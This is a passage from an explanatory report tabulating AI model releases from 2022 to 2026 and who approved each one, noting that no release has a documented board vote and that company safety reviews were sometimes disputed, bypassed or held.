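| Additions to GPT-4, 2022 | Disputed; the joint panel had reportedly approved one of three | A director asked for the paperwork | Possibly bypassed |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Disputed whether the joint panel had to review it | None shown | Possibly bypassed |
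| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's management | None shown; the safety committee did not exist yet | Passed under pressure |
| o1, September 2024 | OpenAI's management, with its board | The committee and the board reviewed it and, OpenAI says, approved it | Passed, with directors involved |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's management | None shown | Passed despite testers' doubts |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's two responsible officers, under its policy | None shown | Overruled from outside after launch |
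| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None shown | Held from outside, then passed |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI's leadership, on staff advice | None shown | Held by executives, then passed with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; no individual or body named | None shown | Held by staff or executives |

None of the ten releases has a documented board vote. The o1 release comes closest, because the company said the board approved it, but there is no record of how.

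The sample is too small and uneven to show that one kind of gate works better than another. OpenAI, alone or through its joint panel, made eight of the ten decisions, mainly because former employees, a lawsuit and the company's own posts have made more of its history public. A company that reviewed its models carelessly and said nothing would not appear in the table.

In the disputes over GPT-4, people argued about whether a review had taken place or was necessary. By 2026 OpenAI was holding back models because of its own test results and publishing some of the unfavorable ones. Over the same period, the board's committee gained the power to halt a release, but the two clearest refusals to proceed, in August and September 2026, both became public as company decisions.
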